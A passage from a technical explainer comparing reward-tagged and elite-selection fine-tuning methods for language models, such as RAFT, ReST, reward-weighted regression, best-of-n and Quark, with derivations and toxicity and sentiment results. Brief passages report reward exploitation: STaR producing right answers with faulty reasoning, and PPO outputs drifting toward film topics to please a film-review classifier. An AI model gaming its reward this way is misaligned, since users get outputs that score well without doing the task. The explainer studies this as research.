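$$L_{\text{FA}} = \begin{cases} -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } \tilde r > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They set $\tau$ to 0 on the normalized scale, which keeps every response with an above-average score. If the scores are symmetric around their mean, that is about half the data, a far larger elite fraction than the classical method uses. They run only one round, and the training never samples from the model it is improving.

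Hu and colleagues describe conditional alignment, rather than filtering alignment, as "based on the cross-entropy method". But conditional alignment trains on every response, with no threshold or second round, so they may have meant the cross-entropy loss.

*RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning; Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) works in stages. Each stage takes a batch of prompts, samples $K$ responses to each from the current model, and fine-tunes that model on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. The stages repeat with new samples until the reward stops rising. The elite fraction is $1/K$, but RAFT ranks each response only against others to the same prompt. The reward model was trained on comparisons within a prompt, so its scores may not be comparable across prompts. As with Quark's ranked groups, the reward scale doesn't matter. Because sampling, scoring and fine-tuning are separate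 steps, the system can load one model at a time. RAFT can also subtract a KL penalty from each score before ranking.

ReST (reinforced self-training) reuses each set of samples for several rounds of fine-tuning. In its Grow step, the current model generates a large dataset. Several Improve steps then fine-tune the model on the responses in this dataset that pass a reward threshold, which rises with each step. Caglar Gulcehre and colleagues introduced ReST in 2023 and tested it on machine translation, where it improved both automatic scores and human ratings, according to *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024). The rising threshold resembles the classical cross-entropy method, but the classical method applies each new threshold to fresh samples from the refitted distribution, while ReST's later Improve steps still select from responses generated by an earlier version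 of the model.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) simplified ReST for math and programming problems, where a response is either correct or incorrect. Their version, ReST-EM, samples many solutions per problem, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes on them until the reward on validation problems stops improving. Because rewards are only 0 or 1, raising the threshold between those values would not change which responses are selected. The elite fraction is the share of correct solutions. ReST-EM also leaves out the human-written examples that ReST adds to its samples.

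ReST starts each round of fine-tuning from the latest model, while ReST-EM starts from the original base model and uses the latest model only to generate data. Singh and colleagues found that starting from the base model gave comparable results on the training task and much better results on other tasks. In the classical cross-entropy method without smoothing, the starting point hardly matters, because an exact refit depends only on the elite set. Gradient descent needs starting weights, and changes to them can add up over the rounds if each round starts from the latest model.

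Thomas Anthony and colleagues introduced expert iteration in 2017. It uses tree search to look ahead from the current policy's choices and find better ones, which the policy then learns to imitate through supervised training. Search thus replaces the elite threshold as the way to get good examples. ReST-EM uses plain random sampling for this step, but Singh and colleagues suggest that search could improve it.

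A related method, STaR (self-taught reasoner), generates a single solution per problem. If the solution is wrong, the model is prompted with the correct answer to generate reasoning that leads to it. Singh and colleagues found in preliminary tests that providing the answer produced many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning. These solutions pass a check of the final answer, so they enter the elite set.

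The main differences are as follows:

| Procedure | Selection | Training data | Fine-tuning starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | Top fraction of all samples | Fresh samples each round | No starting point needed for an exact refit |
| Filtering alignment | Fixed threshold for all prompts | One fixed dataset | The supervised fine-tuned model |
| RAFT | Best of $K$ for each prompt | Fresh samples each round | The current model |
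| ReST | Rising threshold for all prompts | Samples reused over several steps, plus human examples | The current model |
| ReST-EM | Every correct solution | Fresh samples each round | The base model |

### The effect of prompt difficulty

The classical method solves one problem at a time, so all the samples can sensibly be compared with one another. A language model has to handle thousands of prompts of unequal difficulty, so a single threshold favors samples from the easy prompts.

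Suppose a model samples 10 solutions to each of two math problems, and the elite set consists of all correct solutions. The model solves the easy problem 80 percent of the time and the hard one 5 percent of the time, so the expected number of elite solutions is 8 for the easy problem and 0.5 for the hard one. About 94 percent of the expected elite set (8 out of 8.5) therefore comes from a problem the model can already solve, and there is a 60 percent chance that the hard problem contributes nothing.

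The imbalance matters because all problems share the same weights and a limited number of updates. With unlimited capacity and training time, a model could fit the solutions to each problem separately, and the imbalance would matter only when a problem had no correct solution. The easy problem's share of the gradient may be smaller than 94 percent, because the model already gives its solutions a high probability and has less to learn from them, but it still takes up most of the computation.

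A reward model can cause the same imbalance even when the questions are equally difficult. If it tends to score answers to cooking questions higher than answers to legal ones, a common threshold will fill the elite set with cooking answers, including mediocre ones.

Ranking within each prompt, as RAFT does, gives each math problem one place in the elite set. But the best of 10 solutions to the hard problem is wrong 60 percent of the time, and the model would then train on a wrong solution. Developers can also require the top-ranked solution to be correct. The easy problem then almost always contributes one solution and the hard problem contributes one 40 percent of the time, so the easy problem's share of the expected elite set falls to 71 percent. Developers can also sample more solutions to hard problems, but this takes more compute. For a 95 percent chance of at least one correct solution,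 the hard problem needs 59 samples and the easy one needs 2.

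## In what sense do these methods approximate reinforcement learning?

Reward tags and elite selection both raise the reward without computing its gradient. The simplest way to relate them to reinforcement learning is to imagine a model with unlimited capacity, trained until its loss is as low as possible. Under each method, this model learns a particular distribution over responses, called the method's target, which we can compare with the distribution that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty.

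### What a perfectly trained tagged model writes

Let $\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)$ be the distribution of responses to prompt $x$ in the training data, and let $c$ be the tag for the top reward level. The supervised loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. After tag $c$, an ideal model therefore writes each response as often as it occurs among the responses with that tag. By Bayes' rule, this share is

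$$\pi(y \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, y)}{p(c \mid x)}$$

The formula for written feedback in Luo and colleagues' work has the same form. Suppose a response earns the top tag exactly when its reward reaches a threshold $\tau$. Then $p(c \mid x,y)$ is 1 or 0, and the denominator is $\rho$, the fraction of responses to this prompt that earned the tag:

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)/\rho & \text{if } r(x,y) \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

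Conditioning on the top tag removes the responses below the threshold and leaves the relative proportions of the rest unchanged. Each remaining response becomes $1/\rho$ times as probable, where $\rho$ is the fraction of responses that earned the tag. The log ratio is therefore $\ln(1/\rho)$ for all of them, and so is the KL divergence from the data distribution. This divergence is 0.69 nats if half the responses earned the tag and 2.30 nats if one in ten did.

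The fraction $\rho$ of answers that earned the top tag differs from prompt to prompt. If $\rho$ is 90 percent for an easy question and 1 percent for a hard one, the same tag corresponds to a target shift of 0.11 nats for the easy question and 4.61 nats for the hard one.

PPO's penalty measures divergence from the reference model, whereas the reward tag's penalty measures divergence from whatever produced the training data. The two penalties are the same if the reference model wrote all the training responses, which was not the case for Hu and colleagues' mixed dataset.

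Filtering alignment with threshold $\tau$ has the same target as tagging, because it trains on exactly the responses that would carry the top tag. For an ideal model, the low-reward examples would add nothing. Any advantage of tagging over filtering must come from how a real, limited model learns.

### The optimum of reward minus a KL penalty

The reinforcement learning objective also has an exact solution. Define

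$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective for one prompt, the reference model cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left( r - \beta \ln \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \right) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

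The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference model with every response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, one more point of reward multiplies a response's odds by 7.4. With $\beta = 0.05$, it multiplies them by about 485 million, so the best policy strongly prefers the highest-scoring response.

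Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this solution as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They introduce an event, "this response is optimal", and set its probability to the exponential of the reward, which requires that the reward is never positive. By Bayes' rule, $\pi^*$ is then the distribution of responses given that the response is optimal. For example, if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and $\beta = 1$, the optimum is the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive.

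KL-penalized reinforcement learning and reward tags thus apply the same rule to different evidence. A threshold tag records only whether the reward passes a cutoff, while the exponential increases smoothly with the reward. A developer could in principle remove this difference by assigning the top tag at random, with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. If the reference model wrote the data, an ideal tagged model given that tag would then sample from $\pi^*$.

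Korbak and colleagues also use this view to explain the KL term. Without it, the optimum puts all its probability on the best response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They cite translation, summarization and dialogue among the tasks where training for reward alone made text less fluent or less varied. They conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models, because maximizing reward fails without the divergence, and minimizing a divergence works without reinforcement learning. Their more useful point here is that choosing a target and approximating it are separate steps, and either can go wrong. The cut and the exponential are two choices of target. Korbak and colleagues treat the cut as a natural choice for a strict requirement, such as never cursing.

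The theory describes an end point that training may never reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls such limiting results only suggestive of what happens in practice.

### Four responses under both rules

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses. The cut keeps those with rewards of at least 2. The last column uses $\beta \approx 0.58$, which gives the exponential the same KL divergence as the cut.

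| Response | Reward | Reference | Cut | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.015 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.063 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.667 | 0.240 |
| D | 3 | 0.10 | 0.333 | 0.681 |
| Mean reward | | 1.00 | 2.33 | 2.59 |
| KL from reference (nats) | | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The cut keeps 30 percent of the distribution, so its KL divergence from the reference is $\ln(1/0.3) = 1.20$ nats. It leaves C twice as probable as D, as in the reference, although D is better. At the same divergence, the exponential keeps a little probability on A and B but puts far more on D than the cut does. No distribution at this divergence can have a higher mean reward, because it would then also exceed $\pi^*$ on reward minus the penalty, which $\pi^*$ maximizes. The exponential would reach the cut's mean reward of 2.33 at a divergence of only 0.82 nats.

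The gap arises only when there are more than two reward levels. If each response is either correct or incorrect, as on math problems with a checkable answer, hard selection keeps all the correct responses and discards the rest, which gives the maximum reward at the lowest possible KL divergence.

Selecting the best of several samples comes closer to the exponential than a fixed cut does, at least in this example. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive the exact distribution of the selected response in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If $F(y)$ is the chance that a reference sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower, the best of $n$ samples is $y$ with probability $F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$. With $n = 8$, response D has a probability of $1 - 0.9^8 = 0.57$, the mean reward is 2.51 and the KL divergence is 1.12 nats. The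 exponential reaches a mean reward of 2.54 at the same divergence. Best-of-$n$ selection favors D over C because D is selected from every group in which it appears, while the fixed cut treats them alike. RAFT, which fine-tunes on the best of $K$ responses to each prompt, targets this distribution in its first stage.

Researchers often compute the divergence of best-of-$n$ as $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which would be 1.20 nats here. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound. The formula is accurate when each response is so improbable that a group rarely contains the same one twice, as with long texts.

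*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) compares the win rate of best-of-$n$, the chance that its response beats one from the reference model, with the highest possible win rate at each KL divergence. Best-of-$n$ is always less than one percentage point below it. Win rate depends only on which response scores higher, so the gap in mean reward could still be larger when the best response scores far above the rest.

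It is unclear how much a gap of 0.26 points would matter to users, because the reward is usually the score of an imperfect reward model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses earlier experiments that compared an explicit KL penalty with stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the reward model's score but did not raise the true reward.

### Reward-weighted regression as a fit to the optimum

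Reward-weighted regression approaches the exponential target with a supervised loss. The divergence of the model from $\pi^*$ is

$$\text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \text{constant} - \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left( e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right)$$

because averaging over $\pi^*$ is the same as averaging over the reference model with weights $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. A developer can sample from the reference model, multiply each response's loss by $e^{r/\beta}$ and fine-tune as usual. Hu and colleagues used this loss without the factor $1/Z(x)$. Prompts whose responses generally score well then count for more, which would make no difference to an ideal model but does affect one with limited capacity. As with tags, the data also have to come from the reference model for the target to be exactly $\pi^*$.

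They set $\beta$ to 5 on normalized scores. A response with a score of 2.5 then has a weight of 1.65, and one with a score of −2.5 has a weight of 0.61, so the best responses count less than three times as much as the worst. If the scores for each prompt followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the target's mean score would be 0.2 above that of the data, and its KL divergence from the data would be 0.02 nats. For filtering alignment with a threshold of 0, the target's mean score would be 0.8 above that of the data, and the divergence would be 0.69 nats. Their experiment therefore tested a very mild version of reward-weighted regression.

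Lowering $\beta$ sets a higher target for improvement but makes the weights more uneven. At the value used for the four responses, the weights of A, B, C and D are 1, 5.7, 32 and 183. Response D makes up a tenth of the samples but has 68 percent of the total weight. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* that the resulting uneven gradients limit how much a model can learn from each batch. Tagged training gives all examples the same weight.

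Supervised methods and reinforcement learning can share a target but measure the distance to it in opposite directions. Reinforcement learning minimizes $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$, an average over the policy's own responses, while supervised training minimizes $\text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, an average over the target's responses. Both are zero when the model matches the target exactly, but a limited model has to compromise, and the direction determines how. If a model matches the cut distribution except that it gives 1 percent of its probability to rejected responses, the supervised divergence is about 0.01 nats, but the reinforcement learning divergence is infinite because the target gives those responses no probability. Supervised training can therefore leave a small share of bad responses. This need not be a serious disadvantage, since Korbak and colleagues point to a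 method that uses the supervised direction and performs about as well as KL-penalized reinforcement learning.

There is also a direct link to policy gradients. If the current model has just written the samples, one small gradient step on the elite responses follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big( \mathbf{1}(r \ge \tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big) = \nabla_\theta \Pr(r \ge \tau)$$

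where $\mathbf{1}(r \ge \tau)$ is 1 for elite responses and 0 for the rest. This is an ordinary policy gradient, for a reward that counts only whether a response clears the threshold. The equality holds only for the first step, because the supervised loss has no ratio like PPO's.

### How far repeated selection can go

A single cut leaves the good responses in their original proportions, but a second round can raise the threshold. Assume that every refit is exact and that no responses tie. The first round keeps the top fraction $\rho$ of the starting distribution. The second keeps the top $\rho$ of what is left, which is the top $\rho^2$ of the start. After $n$ rounds, the model samples from the top $\rho^n$, and since this is still a cut, its total KL cost is

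$$\ln \frac{1}{\rho^n} = n \ln \frac{1}{\rho}$$

The earlier example with five answers follows the same pattern, although ties made its fractions irregular. Its two rounds kept 15 percent of the starting distribution, and their KL divergences of 0.92 and 0.98 nats add up to $\ln(1/0.15) = 1.90$.

In this ideal case, a single round with an elite fraction of $\rho^n$ would end at the same distribution, but several rounds require fewer samples. To collect 100 examples from the top 0.1 percent in a single round, a developer needs about 100,000 responses. With three rounds and an elite fraction of 0.1, 1,000 responses per round are enough, or 3,000 in all.

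Real training falls short of this for several reasons. A finite sample can miss the best responses. If scores are noisy, some of the elite responses were selected by luck. The model also has to represent the elite distribution. De Vries and colleagues describe each round as a reweighting followed by a projection onto the distributions the model can represent, and the formula assumes that this projection is exact. If the first refit instead puts 75 percent of its probability on the top tenth and spreads the rest like the starting distribution, the next selection reaches the top 1.3 percent of the start instead of the top 1 percent, and a quarter of the refitted model's responses still come from the starting distribution. But an imperfect fit can also produce responses better than any in the elite set, as in the search for a hidden string.

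The divergence also has an upper limit. Beirami and colleagues give the example of two equally likely responses, one better than the other, where best-of-$n$ sampling can never move more than $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats from the reference, however large $n$ is. With the four responses above, the limit is $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats, when only D is left. Further selection then changes nothing, and the distribution has collapsed just as it does under reinforcement learning without a KL term.

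### A guarantee of improvement

The cut doesn't achieve the highest possible reward for its KL divergence, but it can't lower the average reward. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) rely on a general form of this result in $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a paper on a robot-control model trained with tags for good and bad actions. If each action in a reference policy is reweighted by the probability that it counts as an improvement, and this probability increases with the action's advantage, the new policy earns at least as much reward as the old one. They credit the result to Frans and colleagues and to a 2018 paper by Qing Wang and colleagues on imitation learning.

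Frans and colleagues prove it for any weighting function $f$ that is bounded, never negative and never decreasing in the advantage. For a language model that gives one response and receives one reward, the proof takes a few lines. The advantage is the reward minus a constant for the prompt, so $f$ can be written as a function of the reward. The mean reward after reweighting is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}(r) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big(r\, f(r)\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big(f(r)\big)}$$

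If we draw two responses independently from the reference model, with rewards $r$ and $r'$, the one with the higher reward never has the lower weight $f$, so $(r - r')(f(r) - f(r'))$ is never negative. Its average is $2\,\mathbb{E}(r f) - 2\,\mathbb{E}(r)\,\mathbb{E}(f)$, which can't be negative either. Dividing by $2\,\mathbb{E}(f)$ gives $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}(r) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}(r)$. For tasks with many actions, Frans and colleagues combine this argument with a standard theorem that improving the choice in every situation can't lower the total return.

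Both the cut and the exponential meet the condition on $f$. In the four-response example, the cut has $\mathbb{E}(r f) = 0.7$ and $\mathbb{E}(f) = 0.3$, and dividing the first by the second gives the mean of 2.33.

The guarantee covers only the top tag, because a tag for a middle level gives weight to that level and none to better responses. It compares the tagged model only with the average of the data. That average is low when the dataset is full of rejected answers, so a model could satisfy the theorem and still be worse than the fine-tuned model it started from. The proof also assumes that the true expected reward of each response is known, although one random outcome may not reveal it, and that sampling from the reweighted policy is exact. Frans and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are idealized.

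### Strengthening a tag with guidance

A developer can strengthen a tag's effect without retraining the model by using classifier-free guidance. This technique compares the model's predictions with and without the tag and exaggerates the difference. It comes from diffusion models, which generate images or robot actions by removing noise step by step. *CFG-Policy* (2026) traces it to a 2022 paper by Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans. An earlier form of guidance used a separate classifier to steer generation toward a requested property.

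For a tag $c$ and a guidance strength $w$, the guided policy is

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi(y \mid x, c)}{\pi(y \mid x)} \right)^{w}$$

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to $p(c \mid x, y)$, the probability that response $y$ earns the tag. A strength of 0 gives the untagged model, a strength of 1 gives the ordinary tagged model, and higher values give the tag more weight than that. One network can learn both the tagged and untagged distributions if some training examples omit the tag. Frans and colleagues omitted it from 10 percent of the examples, and Amin and colleagues from 30 percent.

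The effect is easiest to see with an inconsistent grader. Suppose a grader approves the four responses with probabilities 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the tag records whether it approved.

| Guidance strength | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 2.30 | 0.85 |
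| 3 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 2.52 | 1.13 |

The improvement theorem still applies, because a non-decreasing function raised to a positive power is also non-decreasing. If the approval probability were proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, a strength of $w$ would have the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $w$. Developers could then try several KL trade-offs on one trained model, whereas reward-weighted regression needs a new training run for each.

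With a strict threshold tag, guidance should have no effect, because the approval probability is either 0 or 1, and raising either number to a power leaves it unchanged. Frans and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that changing the guidance strength still improved results. This is probably because a trained network only approximates the sharp boundary, which leaves differences for guidance to amplify.

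They also used the goal that a simulated robot should reach as the tag. Raising the strength from 1 to 3 increased the success rate from 4 to 30 percent on a giant maze and from 13 to 37 percent on a task where a robot moved a cube using camera images, but lowered it from 46 to 41 percent on a maze with teleporters. Success generally grew with the strength, but on some tasks it declined beyond a certain point, probably because the policy had moved too far from its data. Amin and colleagues found that high strengths pushed their robots toward overly aggressive motions. They used moderate strengths, such as 1.5 to 2.5, and relied mainly on a stricter threshold for the positive tag.

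These experiments use continuous actions. For a language model, developers can apply the formula to each token's probabilities, but this only approximates guidance on whole responses, because the probabilities have to be rescaled to sum to 1 at every token and the rescaling factors depend on the tokens chosen so far.

### Is conditional alignment "based on the cross-entropy method"?

The Bayes derivation gives Hu and colleagues' description a defensible meaning. A tag that marks every response above a threshold leads an ideal model to the same distribution as a single elite refit with that threshold on the same data. But Hu and colleagues make the claim in their introduction without deriving it, and their method section gives only the tagged loss.

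The reward-tag procedure never resamples, so it can at best match the first round of the cross-entropy method. Even that match is imperfect, because a tag with a score to one decimal place selects a narrow band of scores instead of everything above a threshold. If the scores for each prompt followed a standard normal distribution, a tag of 2.0 would cover about 0.54 percent of responses, with a mean score of 2.0 and a KL divergence of 5.2 nats from the original distribution. An elite set of all scores above 1.95 would hold 2.6 percent, with a mean of 2.3 and a divergence of 3.7 nats. The band has a lower mean and a higher divergence because it excludes the best responses along with the poor ones.

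When they used the model, they requested a score of 5.0, well above most of the scores in their data. If no training response has a given tag, the numerator and denominator in Bayes' rule are both zero, so the derivation doesn't determine what the model should write. The model may still extrapolate sensibly from lower scores, but neither the Bayes derivation nor the improvement theorem covers that case.

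Quark is closer to the cross-entropy method because its top reward token marks the best fifth of samples, which corresponds to an elite fraction of 0.2, and because it repeats the ranking on new samples.

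## What happens when tagging and sampling are repeated?

Conditional alignment trains on a fixed set of responses, so it never scores the new responses the model generates. In 2022, Lu and colleagues introduced Quark, which combines reward tags with the sampling loop of the cross-entropy method. They designed it to remove unwanted behaviors, such as toxic language, that models had learned in pretraining.

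### The pool and its tokens

Quark starts with a pretrained model $p_0$, a set of prompts and a reward function. It then works as follows:

1. The starting model writes a response to each prompt without any tag. The system scores these responses and stores them in a pool.
2. The system sorts the pool by reward and cuts it into $K$ groups of equal size. Each group has its own token, from $r_1$ for the lowest rewards to $r_K$ for the highest.
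3. The model trains on examples from all the groups, with the group's token in front of the prompt.
4. The model writes new responses under $r_K$. They join the pool, and the process returns to step 2.

When the trained model is in use, every prompt begins with $r_K$.

Old responses stay in the pool, but their tokens can change. Suppose $K$ is 5 and the pool starts with five responses. The model then writes five more conditioned on the best token, with rewards of 0.97, 0.95, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.60.

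| Token | Rewards in the first pool | Rewards in the second pool |
|---|---|---|
| $r_5$ | 0.90 | 0.97, 0.95 |
| $r_4$ | 0.70 | 0.90, 0.88 |
| $r_3$ | 0.50 | 0.80, 0.70 |
| $r_2$ | 0.40 | 0.60, 0.50 |
| $r_1$ | 0.20 | 0.40, 0.20 |

The response with a reward of 0.90 drops from the top group to the second. The best token therefore means "among the best fifth so far", and the reward needed to earn it rises as the model improves. The token always has training examples, unlike the score of 5.0 that Hu and colleagues requested.

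The classical cross-entropy method discards old samples after each round. Keeping them makes the reward needed to enter the top group rise more slowly. This example assumes that every fit is exact, no rewards tie and each round adds as many responses as the first. The first sort puts the best 20 percent of the starting model's distribution in the top group. In the second pool, half the responses come from the starting model and half from that best 20 percent. The top fifth of this pool is equivalent to the best 6.7 percent of the starting distribution, whereas fresh samples alone would give the best 4 percent.

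| Sort | Top group with fresh samples only | Top group with a growing pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | best 20% of the start | best 20% of the start |
| 2 | best 4% | best 6.7% |
| 3 | best 0.8% | best 2.9% |
| 4 | best 0.16% | best 1.4% |

After $n$ sorts, the top group of a growing pool covers the best $1/\binom{n+4}{4}$ of the starting distribution. The rise is slower, but the pool keeps every good response from the early rounds, and its older responses supply examples for the lower tokens.

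### The loss

Quark draws a group $k$ at random, with equal chances, then an example from that group, and maximizes

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) \;-\; \beta \sum_{t} \text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, r_k, y_{<t})\big)$$

The first term is the same as in conditional alignment. The second compares the two models' predictions at every position of the stored response. The starting model makes its predictions without a reward token.

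Lu and colleagues compute each KL term exactly, by summing over every token in the vocabulary. Estimating it from only the token that comes next in the text takes less computation. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the starting model and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the trained one. The exact divergence is 0.047 nats, while the single-token estimate is −0.18, 0 or 0.69, depending on which token comes next. The estimate is right on average if the tokens come from the starting model, but any one value can be far off.

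Quark includes its KL penalty in the loss, so gradient descent acts on it directly, whereas PPO's penalty affects the weights only through the noisy policy gradient. Quark also measures the divergence in the opposite direction from PPO, so its penalty becomes large when the trained model gives almost no probability to a token that the starting model often generates.

For an ideal model, this penalty works like the smoothing in the classical cross-entropy method. If $d$ is the distribution of the next token among the examples in a group, the two terms together are largest when

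$$p_\theta = \frac{d + \beta\, p_0}{1+\beta}$$

The toxicity experiment used $\beta = 0.05$, so the model mixes 95 percent of the group's distribution with 5 percent of the starting model's. In a 20-token response, about one token would come from the starting model.

### Removing toxic language from GPT-2

Lu and colleagues tested Quark on GPT-2 Large, which has about 0.8 billion parameters. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings that tend to make language models produce offensive text. They trained on 85,000 of these and tested on 10,000 that were not toxic themselves. The reward came from the Perspective API, a Google service that rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is. Training ran for 8,000 updates with batches of 128, five reward groups and 16 rounds of sampling, and took about 100 GPU hours.

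At test time, the model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt. The main measure is the highest toxicity score among the 25, averaged over all prompts. A second measure is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored above 0.5. Lu and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is how poorly another language model, here the larger GPT2-XL, predicts the text. Low perplexity usually indicates fluent text. The last three columns use WritingPrompts, a set of story prompts that were not used in training.

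| Model | Maximum toxicity | Prompts with toxic text | Perplexity | Maximum toxicity, stories | Prompts with toxic text, stories | Perplexity, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 | 0.572 | 61.0% | 12.99 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.41 | 0.343 | 15.6% | 42.53 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 | 0.234 | 4.8% | 15.49 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 | 0.193 | 1.8% | 14.49 |

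DExperts leaves GPT-2 unchanged and uses two other models, one of them trained on toxic text, to steer its choice of each token. PPO and Quark both reduced toxicity far more than DExperts did and damaged fluency much less. Quark did slightly better than PPO on every measure in the table. Diversity, the number of distinct word sequences relative to the length of the text, was about the same for PPO and Quark.

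Human raters saw a smaller difference. On the RealToxicityPrompts test, Quark and PPO tied, with raters judging each one's text less toxic than the other's in 12 percent of comparisons, although Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic than all the other methods. On the story prompts, Quark won 15 percent of the toxicity comparisons and PPO 8 percent. Raters also found Quark's text more fluent, by 28 to 18 percent on RealToxicityPrompts and by 32 to 20 percent on the story prompts.

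Quark's lead over PPO in the automatic evaluation on the first set is only 0.022, and the paper gives no error bars. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not do enough runs for stable confidence intervals. They built the PPO baseline themselves and describe a search over settings for Quark but not for PPO. The Perspective API supplied both the reward and the test score, so part of each method's gain could reflect quirks of the scorer.

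The scorer has also changed over time. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* rescored Lu and colleagues' trained model in late 2023 and found a maximum toxicity of 0.148 instead of 0.196, a shift more than twice as large as Quark's lead over PPO. The paper did not rescore PPO, so its claim that its own method cut toxicity by 62 percent compared with PPO mixes two versions of the scorer. Its comparison with Quark is fairer. It replaced Quark's new tokens with words, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic", and reached 0.082. The words presumably helped because the model already knew their meaning. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) also copies the 2022 scores of PPO and Quark, so it is not an independent replication of them.

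### Sentiment and repetition

The second experiment used the same model and settings to change the tone of a text. The prompts came from web pages, and the reward came from a classifier that rates text as positive or negative.

| Measure | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations of negative prompts (goal: high) | 0% | 43.1% | 46.6% |
| Positive continuations of neutral prompts (goal: high) | 50.0% | 94.1% | 95.0% |
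| Positive continuations of positive prompts (goal: low) | 99.1% | 32.2% | 27.5% |
| Positive continuations of neutral prompts (goal: low) | 50.0% | 3.7% | 2.8% |

Quark again had a small lead and slightly lower perplexity. Human raters also preferred its tone more often than PPO's. When the goal was positive text, they preferred Quark's in 16 percent of comparisons and PPO's in 6 percent. When the goal was negative text, they preferred Quark's in 37 percent and PPO's in 21 percent.

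The sample outputs suggest how a model can exploit such a reward, which here came from a classifier trained on film reviews. Lu and colleagues print three of PPO's positive continuations, and two of them drift into films or acting, although the prompts have nothing to do with either. Quark's three continuations stay on topic. Three examples from each method are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the raters' view that Quark's text was somewhat more relevant to the prompts.

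The third experiment dealt with repetition. Small language models often get stuck in loops when they always choose the most probable next token. In one example, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles generated text in which an officer is "promoted to Lieutenant Colonel" year after year. Lu and colleagues calculated the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that were not repeats, and multiplied the three shares to get the reward. They used the smallest GPT-2 model and eight reward groups. Training took 60,000 updates and about 600 GPU hours.

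This time they compared Quark with unlikelihood training, a loss that directly lowers the probability of tokens that would repeat earlier text, and left out PPO. Human raters scored the continuations from 1 to 5:

| Training | Diversity | Overall human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| Quark | 0.35 | 2.77 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.61 | 3.00 |
| Quark with unlikelihood | 0.67 | 3.87 |

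The original Wikipedia text had a rating of 4.07. Unlikelihood training has the advantage of penalizing the exact token that repeats, while Quark's reward tag only marks a whole response as repetitive. Because Quark's loss is an ordinary language-modeling loss, Lu and colleagues could add the unlikelihood term to it, and the combination did much better than either method alone.

### What does the loop add to the tags?

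Lu and colleagues also changed parts of the procedure one at a time and measured toxicity on validation prompts. The top row below is the full method. Trigram diversity counts distinct sequences of three words.

| Source of new samples | Groups used in training | Maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Trigram diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, best token | All | 0.194 | 12.72 | 0.83 |
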